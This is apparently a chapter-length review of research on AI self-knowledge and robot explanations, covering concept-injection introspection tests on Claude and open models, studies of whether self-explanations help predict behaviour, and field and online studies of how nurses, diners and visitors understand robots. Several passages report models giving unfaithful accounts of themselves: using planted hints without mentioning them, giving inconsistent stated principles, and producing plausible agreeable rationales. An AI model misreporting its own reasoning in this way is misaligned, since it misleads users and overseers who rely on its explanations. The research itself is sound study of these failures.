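Researchers can also test self-knowledge by changing something inside a model and seeing whether it can report the change. Lindsey (2026) tried this on nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025.

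Lindsey recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, while it read a request such as "Tell me about dust." Lindsey then subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that represented dust. Next, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the model's activations while it answered.

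A second model judged the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to make sense, report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the right concept. The order mattered because adding the pattern for dust makes a model more likely to write "dust", and the model could then infer the injection from that odd word in its own reply.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the most effective injection strength and place in the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models reported one. So a "yes" from Opus 4.1 was good evidence of an injection, but a "no" was only weak evidence that there wasn't one. In one trial with "ocean" injected, it said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions that normally get a "no", and the injections didn't make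 "yes" answers more common.

Even the successful replies contained details that nobody could verify, such as a comparison of the injection to someone switching on a light in a dark room full of tools. Lindsey warns that the model may have made up such descriptions, since the experiment confirms only that it detected something and named it correctly. The model also needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

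Lindsey also tested whether a model could tell its own words from words that someone else had put in its reply. When Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have checked those activations to decide whether it had meant to write the word. The experiment shows that this check can give the wrong answer.

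### Later tests on open models

Many of the 2026 studies used open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and inspect. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar ability in several of these models. At one setting, Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms, and in 4.6% of trials it also named the injected concept.

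Macar and colleagues suspected that the model could detect more injections than it reported, because companies often train models to deny having thoughts. When they removed the part of its activations most closely tied to refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials without an injection. They also found a mechanism inside the model that produces a "no" by default and that some disturbances switch off. An earlier version of Gemma without the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

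*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a much more negative result from eight models. Ferrara altered the models' activations during ordinary test questions and asked them whether anything had changed. From a pair of runs, one altered and one not, the models' reports would have identified the altered one 50.07% of the time, which is no better than guessing. These models had at most 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while Macar and colleagues tested models with 8 billion to 235 billion. Size may explain part of the difference, but Ferrara also made different kinds of changes and used different questions.

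The models that Ferrara tested contained information about whether a run had been altered, but they did not include it in their answers. A simple classifier that read the activations of two of the models distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. After extra training for this task, one model correctly sorted all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

Other studies also found that a model's reports can miss its internal states. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain state" changed how a model behaved, and the model could be trained to name it without error. Without that training, it reported the state at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched control runs. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied an injection in its written replies while its activations showed clear signs of detection. Adding accurate information about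 introspection to the prompt raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

A high score on such a test may still show very little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one, and asked which it was. The model chose correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple classifier reading its activations identified the sentence 99.1% of the time, and a classifier did so 37.2% of the time even before the network had any training. The disturbance is therefore easy to detect, and the model could locate it without knowing what it was or what caused it.

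None of these tests covered a model's explanation of an answer it had reached without interference. A model that can detect a planted concept might still report carrying the 1 when it did the addition another way.

### Predicting the next answer

An explanation can also be useful if it helps people predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 people and answers from GPT-4, which the instructions called a "robot". Participants read a yes/no question and the robot's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, once without the robot's explanation and once with it. For example, if the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the second might be about a sports car.

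| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. The largest gain in accuracy, from 76% to 82%, came when the second question added background facts. When GPT-3.5 wrote the second question, accuracy fell from 56% to 54%. Participants saw each question without the explanation and then with it, so part of the rise in confidence may have come from considering the question twice. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample was too small to measure small effects well.

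The participants' notes show how explanations helped or misled them. One explanation mentioned programmes that provide free school lunches to eligible students, which helped a participant predict the answer about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. Another compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the robot would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

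Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The models could decline to predict, so explanations may have raised accuracy partly by making them decline less often.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used language models as predictors too, but tested explanations from 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Another model then predicted its judgement of a second patient who differed in one or two details. The study scored explanations by the share of the predictor's errors that they removed:

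> score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% of the time with one, the explanation removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. Their explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

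The study tested whether the models' explanations drew on self-knowledge by replacing each one with an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations scored 35.9%, and the replacements scored 31.7%. The difference was smaller in the other four model families, down to 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3. Models' own explanations were slightly better, but explanations from other models provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

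### Plausible stories or usable information

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call self-explanations highly plausible but "questionably faithful". They give three reasons. A language model has no access to the process that produced its answer. Asking it for an explanation may change the answer. And because models tend to agree with users and can make things up, they may give coherent reasons for wrong answers.

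The first reason is too strong as a general claim, since some models can report a planted concept and Ferrara trained one to report changes almost perfectly. It is more accurate for ordinary answers, as the addition example shows. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite other studies that support the third reason, in which people found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers planted hints about the right answer in prompts, models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

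*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that self-explanations contain useful information and that researchers shouldn't discard them just because they are imperfect. But it found that between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the study swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve into the men.

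Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that tests of this kind can measure faithfulness at all, because a model may give different answers to the same question, or change its answer when someone removes a comma. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated the effect of varying answers. Qwen3-32B's answers varied enough that always predicting its most likely answer would have scored only 77.8%, while its explanations scored 35.6%. Random variation therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between the explanations' score and a perfect one, and most of the rest must have other causes.

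The two positions are closer than they appear, because one concerns whether a listener can rely on a particular explanation and the other concerns how much explanations help on average. The average gain matters to a developer who can collect thousands of explanations and compare them with what the model does. A patient usually hears one explanation and can't tell whether it is misleading. Hong and Roth's results suggest that hearing it would make the patient more confident but not much better at predicting what the robot will do. However, they tested people with an old model, and explanations from newer models may help people more.

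Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to assess, rather than as reports on how the model reached its answer. This works well for advice. If a model gives evidence for a diagnosis, a doctor can weigh that evidence whether or not it influenced the model. It doesn't work when someone asks a robot "Why did you drop the cup?", because they want to know what happened.

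### What to ask a robot's language model

The table lists some questions a patient might ask a robot that speaks through a language model.

| Question | What the model can use | How good the answer is likely to be |
|---|---|---|
| What did I ask you to bring? | The text of the conversation, if the model still receives it | Usually good, and the patient can check it |
| Can you lift this tray? | What the developer wrote about the robot | As good as that description |
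| Do you know what this pill is for? | What it learned in training, and a rough internal sign of whether the name is familiar | Useful but sometimes wrong |
| Would you bring me wine if I asked? | Some ability to predict its own short answers | Uncertain, and better tested by asking |
| Why did you suggest the blue cup? | Its instructions and the choice it made | Plausible, and sometimes informative |
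| Why did the cup slip? | Nothing, unless sensor readings reach it | A guess without those readings |

The answer about the tray doesn't need introspection. Lindsey gives the example of a model that, without examining how it works, correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to. A robot can likewise state its load limit correctly because an engineer put the figure in the prompt, but its answer won't change if the arm later weakens. The robot would need a new measurement to detect that.

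A model has a little more information about whether it knows a fact than about how it reached an answer. The Anthropic researchers who traced the addition found that Claude 3.5 Haiku says by default that it can't answer, and that familiar names switch this default off. It declined to say which sport an invented person played. But when asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named one he hadn't written, probably because it recognised his name but didn't know the answer. A robot might similarly admit that it doesn't know the dose of an obscure drug but give a wrong dose for a common one.

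Evidence on whether models can predict their own behaviour is mixed. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same examples, but they struggled when the behaviour involved a long piece of writing. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models on questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A model's stated judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. A robot might therefore predict whether it would agree to bring wine more reliably than how it would tidy a kitchen. The developer can test either prediction by giving the robot the request.

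If the language model itself suggested the blue cup, the reason it gives may contain some information about the choice. If the stated reason is that the cup is light, the developer can test it by describing a heavy blue cup and a light red one and asking again. If the model still suggests the blue cup, its reason was at best incomplete. If a separate program chose the cup, just as a separate program controls the legs of the Spot tour guide, the language model is explaining a decision it didn't make.

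A robot with a camera might also have to answer "Did you see the cup, or just expect it to be there?" *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injected concepts into models that take images as well as text. One model correctly identified 33% of 100 new concepts as injected, and raised false alarms in 0.3% of 972 trials without an injection. A robot could answer the question about the cup far more reliably by checking its saved image.

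A language model may also be wrong when a user asks the robot, "Did you mean to do that?" Opus 4.1 could sometimes distinguish its own words from inserted ones, but Lindsey could also make it accept an inserted word as its own. A robot that stores every command from its language model could instead check whether the model had sent the arm a command to let go.

Researchers are also developing ways to describe a model's activations without asking the model itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that puts activations into words. This method might eventually show an engineer why a model suggested the blue cup, but it couldn't show why the cup slipped unless the model had received force readings.

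## A healthcare robot over five weeks: what users thought they understood and what they did

Hong and Roth's participants became more confident after reading a model's explanations, but hardly better at predicting its answers. They had little time to discover their mistakes, whereas people who share a workplace with a robot see it act every day. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed nursing staff for five weeks to find out how this contact affects their understanding of a robot and their confidence in that understanding.

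### A robot that patrolled patients' rooms

The robot was a TIAGo LITE, a wheeled machine with a touch screen on its chest. Its maker, PAL Robotics, also employed two of the four researchers. The robot patrolled the rehabilitation unit of a healthcare centre, where most patients were elderly, and looked for people lying on the floor, people standing alone in their rooms, and closed doors that should have been open. When it found any of these, the phones of all staff on duty vibrated and showed the room, the type of alert and a picture. Whoever pressed "I handle it" stopped the alarm on the other phones and went to deal with the problem.

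The robot also sent alerts about its own failures, such as getting lost or finding its path blocked. Staff could press a button marked "explain me more" to read an explanation of an alert, which the program looked up in a list. One explanation was that the robot had assumed a door was closed because it could find no path into the room. The robot did not hold conversations or make up reasons, so any exaggerated idea users had of it must have had another source.

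Nine nurses and 22 nursing assistants took part. Two of them had helped design the robot's job over the previous seven months, and the others were new to it. Everyone tried the system in a tutorial held for their shift. The robot then worked day and night, travelling more than 78 km and entering rooms 7,656 times.

### How to score understanding and confidence

Staff answered the same six multiple-choice questions, each with five options, before the tutorial, straight after it, and once a week from then on. One question asked how the robot detects closed doors, and the options included detecting a flat vertical surface and finding no available path into the room. The second is correct, according to the robot's own explanation. The difference could matter on the ward, because the robot might also report a closed door when a trolley is standing in the doorway.

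After each answer, staff rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and said where their knowledge came from. The researchers measured objective understanding, the accuracy of a user's mental model, by the share of correct answers. They measured subjective understanding, how well users think they understand the robot, by the confidence ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

In an invented example, a nurse answers ten questions about a robot in week 1 and again in week 5. Five are about things the nurse can learn on the job, such as what a button does. The other five are about things that nobody has explained and the nurse can't observe, such as how the sensors work. Subtracting 1 from an average rating and dividing by 6 converts it from a 1–7 scale to a 0–1 scale. The gap is the subjective score minus the objective score.

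| Questions | Week | Correct answers | Objective score | Average rating | Subjective score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five the nurse can learn about | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Five the nurse can learn about | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Five the nurse can't learn about | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Five the nurse can't learn about | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

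Over all ten questions, the gap between the nurse's confidence and knowledge grows only from 0.1 to 0.2. Splitting the questions into two sets shows that confidence has risen about as much as knowledge on one set and far more than knowledge on the other.

The size of a single gap doesn't mean much, because a rating of 4 out of 7 is not a claim to be right half the time. Gebellí and colleagues give a similar warning and compare changes in the two scores rather than their levels. Averages also don't show which answers the nurse is sure of. In week 5, for example, the one correct answer about the sensors could have the lowest rating.

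### More confidence without more knowledge

The researchers sorted the questions by whether each person had a chance to learn the answer. The tutorial covered two questions. Staff could learn the answers to two more, about what the robot does after a closed-door alarm and what to do when it is stuck, by working alongside it. The researchers counted the last two, about how it detects standing people and closed doors, as learnable only for staff who had requested a relevant explanation.

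The table shows the average scores. The first two rows compare the same 19 people before and after the tutorial. The other rows compare staff who had worked with the robot for up to a week with staff who had worked with it for at least a month.

| Comparison | Could staff have learned the answers? | Subjective understanding | Objective understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after the tutorial | Yes | 0.14 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.42 |
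| Before and after the tutorial | No | 0.16 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| Up to a week and at least a month | Yes | 0.36 → 0.58 | 0.30 → 0.37 |
| Up to a week and at least a month | No | 0.27 → 0.45 | 0.20 → 0.17 |

The tutorial made staff more confident even about topics it had not covered. Their answers on those topics improved so little that the change could easily be due to chance. The comparison over time shows a similar pattern, but none of its four differences is statistically significant.

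The clearest evidence about contact with the robot comes from the hours people spent logged in to its app. On questions whose answers staff could not have learned, people with more hours felt surer (a correlation of 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match) but were right less often (−0.40). On the learnable questions, confidence rose strongly with hours (0.62), but accuracy was not clearly related to hours (0.10).

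Guessing among five options gives the right answer 20% of the time, so staff with a month's experience did no better than chance on the questions they couldn't learn about. They were more confident on these questions than the newer group, but their confidence was only moderate, at about 3.7 on the seven-point scale compared with 2.6.

Gebellí and colleagues think accuracy could fall with use because the robot worked in ways that people didn't intuitively expect, and nothing on the ward corrected them. A newcomer who guesses at random will sometimes be right, but will be wrong every week after settling on a plausible wrong answer. The staff's accounts partly support this explanation. Before the tutorial, most said they were guessing. Later, those with middling or high confidence increasingly credited their experience of using the robot, but many of those with middling confidence still said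 they were guessing.

Only about 15 people filled in each round of questionnaires because of holidays and shift changes. The two groups in the comparison over time contain 23 and 28 entries, but only 31 people took part, so some people must be counted more than once. The correlations treat 67 questionnaires as separate cases even though many came from the same people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The results may also have other explanations, such as confident people choosing to use the app more. In addition, being logged in doesn't show that someone was using the app.

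The study also used few questions. Once the robot was at work, the unlearnable category contained only the two questions about detection, and only for staff who hadn't asked for an explanation. If the staff who asked were the ones who doubted their answers, those who were confidently wrong would have stayed in the category. The published questionnaire also has two almost identical questions about the "I handle it" button, perhaps because of a misprint, and these are the two questions that the tutorial covered.

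The study is therefore good evidence that users' confidence can fail to match their knowledge on a real ward, but weak evidence of how large the mismatch usually is. The researchers chose a few topics and measured only how accurately users answered questions about them. In an earlier paper, Gebellí, Ros and colleagues (2024) treat the number of things a person knows about a robot as a separate measure, and a nurse could have learned a lot about this robot that the researchers didn't ask about.

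### Whether the illusion of explanatory depth accounts for it

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
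2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding of the items again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They had overestimated it more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that it's easy to tell whether you can name a capital, but hard to say what a complete understanding of a zip would include.

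This fits part of the result on the ward. Both questions about detection concerned mechanisms, where the illusion is strongest. Staff also got a lot of practice dealing with alarms. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people can mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker usually wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, a nurse who has dealt with twenty closed-door alarms could feel familiar with how the robot detects doors.

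But the illusion doesn't explain why confidence grew. Staff rated themselves very low before the tutorial, whereas Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated themselves too high and lowered their ratings when they had to explain. The tutorial also raised staff's confidence about a procedure, what to do when the robot gets stuck. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that becoming comfortable with a system raises people's confidence about all of it, including parts they have only imagined. An experiment in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) makes this more plausible by showing that a drop in confidence can spread in a similar way. Explaining one thing can show people that they overestimated their understanding of unrelated things.

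Staff also answered test questions every week without becoming less confident, which seems surprising if testing punctures the illusion. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, offer a possible reason. They showed 107 people online an AI model's predictions of whether borrowers would fail to repay their loans. An explanation then coloured each fact about a borrower red or blue, depending on whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. The participants rated their understanding at five points:

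| When participants rated their understanding | Average rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

They got only 2.66 of the eight questions right on average, when guessing would give 1.86. Their ratings barely changed after they wrote an explanation and took the test, but dropped sharply when they saw their results. In a second group of 40, who took part with a moderator on a video call, writing an explanation lowered the ratings from 4.60 to 3.95, and the test then raised them slightly.

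A weekly questionnaire without feedback is therefore unlikely to correct anyone's misunderstanding, and staff got little other feedback on the ward. A nurse can handle every closed-door alarm successfully while misunderstanding how the robot detects doors. Suchman's copier users, by contrast, got stuck when they misunderstood the machine, which gave them a reason to reconsider how it worked.

A robot that answers questions at any time could make the problem worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they already know what they could easily look up or ask an AI. Nobody tested this on the ward, but a nurse might feel better informed just because the robot has a button marked "explain me more".

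### A robot that explained its moves

Explanations can also change what kind of thing a robot seems to be. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) showed 92 people online videos of two simulated humanoid robots, one red and one blue, playing Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe. The game has nine small boards that make up one large one, and it is hard to see who is ahead. Both robots chose their moves with the same trained neural network, so neither was the better player.

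Two of the three groups of participants saw one robot explain its moves and the other only announce them. The third group saw both robots only announce their moves. Each participant watched three clips, in which each robot made three moves, and bet on who would win each game. They then rated both robots.

The explanations were rationalisations, produced after the network had chosen a move. A separate program compared the move with 12 human-written rules and generated a justification, such as that the move blocked the opponent from winning a small board.

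Participants gave the explaining robots an average of 12.4 points for human-likeness, compared with 11.0 for their opponents. They also rated the blue robot as livelier when it explained, but the difference wasn't significant for the red robot. The explaining robots talked more, so the extra speech may have raised their ratings regardless of its content.

The explanations did not significantly change how intelligent or competent people rated the robots. The betting was consistent with this. In the two groups where one robot gave explanations, 90 of the 183 bets went to that robot, about half. When neither robot gave explanations, people favoured the red one by 57 bets to 36, so its colour, voice or seat seems to have mattered at least as much as explanations did.

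This result may differ from Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa's finding that speech makes a robot seem more physically capable because they compared a talking robot with a silent one, and here both robots talked. With about 30 people per group and only a few moves to watch, this study could also have missed a small effect on perceived competence. The result is still a reason to treat seeming human and seeming competent as separate impressions. An explanation can make a robot seem more like a person without making people more willing to bet on it, and a designer who measures only perceived competence would miss that change.

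### The explanations people expect

People have expectations about how a robot should explain its actions before it gives any explanation. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, 180 people in the UK each saw a picture of one of three robots and were told that it did household chores by itself. Toyota's Human Support Robot looks like a machine with an arm, Nao is a small humanoid, and Nadine closely resembles a woman. Each person read descriptions of ten actions and wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot for each one, which gave 600 explanations per robot.

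Most of these explanations described the robot as having mental capacities such as knowing, wanting or seeing. For example, one person expected it to say it had learnt that someone makes coffee at a certain time each day. Explanations of this kind made up 64% for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation with human-like appearance was weak, at 0.18, so looks changed expectations much less than the differences between the robots might suggest. Only four of the 1,800 explanations mentioned feelings.

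Appearance mattered more for some details. People more often expected the Toyota robot to mention sensors or scanning. The more human a robot looked, the less they expected it to say that the user had told it to do something. A humanlike robot that was following an order might therefore surprise its user by saying so.

The high totals partly reflect how the researchers sorted the answers. They counted "The fridge was empty" as a mental explanation because it implies that the robot perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" because it implies a desire. A robot with a camera and a stored goal could truthfully give either answer without having much of a mind. The researchers also used only one picture for each level of human-likeness and tested many relationships without correcting for chance findings. They asked what people expect, which may not be what people would find most useful.

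Still, a robot that says "I noticed you were tired" gives the kind of reason most people expect, even if the robot has no information about tiredness. Users may then be satisfied because the robot sounds as they expected, whether or not its explanation is faithful.

### Testing an explanation without relying on satisfaction

These studies show that asking users whether they found explanations clear or satisfying, as developers often do, can't establish whether the explanations work. Staff on the ward felt surer about topics on which they were guessing. Chromik and colleagues' participants rated their understanding highest after exploring the explanations, but then answered only about a third of the test questions correctly on average. Satisfaction is an even weaker sign of knowledge than these ratings, since users can like an explanation for its tone or brevity.

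*When to explain* (Love, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), a field study of how robots should explain their failures to older adults, found that users' preferences were unstable and depended on the context. Users may therefore give a good rating in a demonstration but a worse one on a busy ward.

Satisfaction might even fall when an explanation works as intended. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) compared a tool that only told users what an AI explanation couldn't show with one that also directed them to information that could answer their question. Users found the second tool more useful, and the study suggests the first had made them more aware of what was missing. A robot that tells users where its knowledge ends could get worse ratings than one that covers the gap with a plausible story, even if its users have a more accurate picture.

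In a better test, users would predict what the robot will do and say how sure they are of each prediction. Some questions should be about behaviour the explanation doesn't cover. If staff read that the robot reports a closed door when it finds no path into a room, they should get better at predicting what it will do when a trolley blocks the doorway, but no surer about how it recognises a fall. The test also needs a comparison group that gets no explanation. The field study had no such group, so it can't show what the "explain me more" button contributed.

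Even this test doesn't measure what people do with the robot. Gebellí and colleagues expect trust to depend more on how well users think they understand a robot, and performance to depend more on how well they actually understand it, but they didn't measure trust or performance. On a ward, the developer would also need to find out whether staff who overestimate the robot check on patients less often.

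Staff who suddenly learn how little they understood may get frustrated and stop using the robot. Gebellí and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the gap between what users think they understand and what they actually understand small throughout, which means correcting users early, while they still have few wrong ideas to give up.

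## Robots that say what they cannot do

A talking robot could correct users' mistaken ideas about it early by telling them its limits. Listing the robot's real abilities in a prompt, as the Pepper care robot needed, gives that information only to the language model and not to the person who might rely on the robot too much. Researchers have tried having robots state their limits with a guide robot, a robot waiter and imagined household robots. They mostly measured whether people liked the robot and wanted to use it, which is easier to find out than whether people understood it better.

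### A guide robot that couldn't reach the lift buttons

ROBO-GUIDE is a wheeled robot that leads visitors through a university building with several floors. It can tell which floor it is on, but it can't press the lift buttons or call the lift remotely, so it has to ask the visitor to operate the lift. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (Cameron, Loh and colleagues, 2016) tested how it should ask. The study used four versions of a 90-second video in which a visitor follows the robot to its laboratory. In one version the robot only made requests, and in the others it also stated its limitations, its intentions or both.

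| Moment | Request | Added in the limitations versions | Added in the intentions versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting off | "Please follow me" | "I am here as your tour guide" | "to get to the robot labs" |
| At the lift | "Please press the down button" | "I can't quite reach the buttons" | "to call the lift" |
| In the lift | "Please press ground floor" | "good thing you're here to do that for me" | "for the Robot Labs" |

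The 364 participants, recruited through university mailing lists, each watched one version and rated how clear it was whether, why, when and how a user might need to help. Ratings were on a seven-point scale, with lower scores meaning less ambiguity. The videos with stated limitations averaged 1.87 and the others 3.52. Stated limitations also raised liking from 3.24 to 3.77 out of 5, and willingness to use the robot from 4.26 to 4.57 out of 7.

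Stating the robot's intentions had no overall effect on ambiguity, and slightly increased it, from 3.32 to 3.72, when the robot did not also state its limitations. One likely reason is that visitors already know what a lift button does, but may not know why the robot needs them to press it unless it states its limitation.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not measure whether people help. The questions about willingness included whether the robot would be fun to use and whether people would use it in an unfamiliar building. Cameron and colleagues found that liking, not the drop in ambiguity, accounted for the increase in willingness. The limitations versions were friendlier as well as more informative, and "I am here as your tour guide" isn't a limitation. A robot that said flatly "I can't press buttons" might have reduced ambiguity just as much without making anyone keener to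 use it.

In this experiment, admitting a limit had no significant effect on how honest or competent the robot seemed. Cameron and colleagues suggest that trust may have been near its ceiling because the robot did everything else well. A ceiling could hide a rise in trust but not a fall, so the result is some evidence against a worry designers may have, that a robot will lose trust it deserves if it admits a limit, at least when the limit is as harmless as not reaching a button.

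*Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) observed passers-by helping a robot on the street. They could look through a peephole on the robot and read what it was unsure about, such as a pile of leaves and a puddle in its way. People stepped in to help 29 times, and in 27 of those cases they had read the display first. Groups often laughed and called the robot cute, but one person disliked it, saying robots should be "very binary". The count leaves out people who read the display and walked on, so it doesn't show how much the message increased helping.

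### A robot waiter that warned its guests

People can guess from ROBO-GUIDE's appearance that it will have trouble with a button, but they can't see how well a robot recognises speech. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of dealing with this in a mock restaurant. ARI, a humanoid robot 1.6 metres tall, worked as the waiter, using GPT-4 to seat guests and take orders by itself.

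Suppose the robot asked how many people were in the party and misheard the answer as "Mirchi". The baseline version apologised and asked again. The reactive version also said that its speech recognition had failed and that it had understood "Mirchi". The proactive version apologised like the baseline, but it had already told guests what it would do for them, warned them that it might not understand everything, and asked them to repeat themselves if that happened. It had also said that it worked best if they kept to the flow of the conversation.

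The analysis included 113 of the 120 people recruited. Each visited the restaurant three times and met the same version every time. On the third visit, they ordered for themselves and for two friends, one vegan and one gluten intolerant. Participants gave the ratings in the table after the first visit.

| Measure | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (1–5) | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
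| Willingness to use the robot again (1–5) | 3.48 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| Ease of use (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Trust in its performance (1–7) | 4.59 | 4.74 | 4.83 |
| Words per utterance, first visit | 3.92 | 3.89 | 4.63 |
| Words per utterance, third visit | 6.92 | 7.51 | 8.15 |
| One-word utterances, all visits | 10.6% | 13.3% | 7.7% |

Reimann and colleagues found significant differences only in the enjoyment and willingness ratings, and only between the proactive and baseline robots. The test statistic they report for willingness is too small to be significant, but the averages suggest a misprint rather than a false result. As with ROBO-GUIDE, admitting a weakness did not lower trust.

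Guests also made longer, more conversational requests after the proactive robot warned them that it might not understand. One guest of the baseline robot ordered by saying "Pizza", while a guest of the proactive robot explained a friend's diet and asked what the restaurant had. Reimann and colleagues take the longer sentences as a sign that guests felt confident the robot could cope with them, but guests may also have been matching the robot's longer opening speech. This robot could handle conversational orders, but with a weaker one the same change might have caused more errors.

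The warning did not make the robot understand better. In ten randomly chosen recordings of each version, Reimann and colleagues counted three misunderstandings with the baseline robot, seven with the reactive one and five with the proactive one. But guests started speaking before the robot was listening in eight cases with the baseline robot, two with the reactive one and none with the proactive one. The warning also told guests what to do when the robot heard nothing. In the lowest-rated visits, those who had heard the warning responded to this failure by repeating themselves, often with visible frustration, while guests of the baseline robot looked confused and waited.

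The reactive robot could explain only the problems it detected. If its microphone picked up nothing, it explained nothing, much as the Xerox copier could not notice that a user had gone wrong. It also raised problems that didn't matter. When a hungry guest asked it to be quick, it agreed, then asked what the guest had meant by "find 500", a recognition error. The proactive robot warned people too often, repeating its warning on every visit. The people who knew social robots best rated it much lower than others did, but there were only three of them.

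### Explaining a limit after a failure

A robot can also mention a limit when that limit interferes with a request. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) studied this online with 162 people, who each read one of six stories about a household robot. In one story, a user asks the robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter, but another household member is having the counter painted and has told the robot to keep off it.

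Everyone rated four versions of the robot's response. In the first, the robot did nothing and explained nothing. In the other three, it found an alternative, such as putting the groceries on the table, and each version explained more than the last. The table gives invented example wording for each version of the groceries story, but the percentages cover all six stories.

| What the explanation contained | Illustration | Responses calling the robot's action appropriate | Responses calling the explanation helpful |
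|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and no alternative action | None | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| The type of conflict | "Your request conflicted with a rule." | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| The reason for the conflict | "I was told to keep off the counter because of wet paint." | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| The reasons for the conflict and for the alternative | "The counter has wet paint, and the table was the nearest free surface." | 76.5% | 93.2% |

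The robot took the same action at the last three levels, but people found the action much more appropriate when they knew the reasons for it. One participant who had read only the type of conflict asked, "but what rules?" Lee and colleagues used only true reasons in these stories, so the study can't show whether an invented reason would have made the action just as acceptable.

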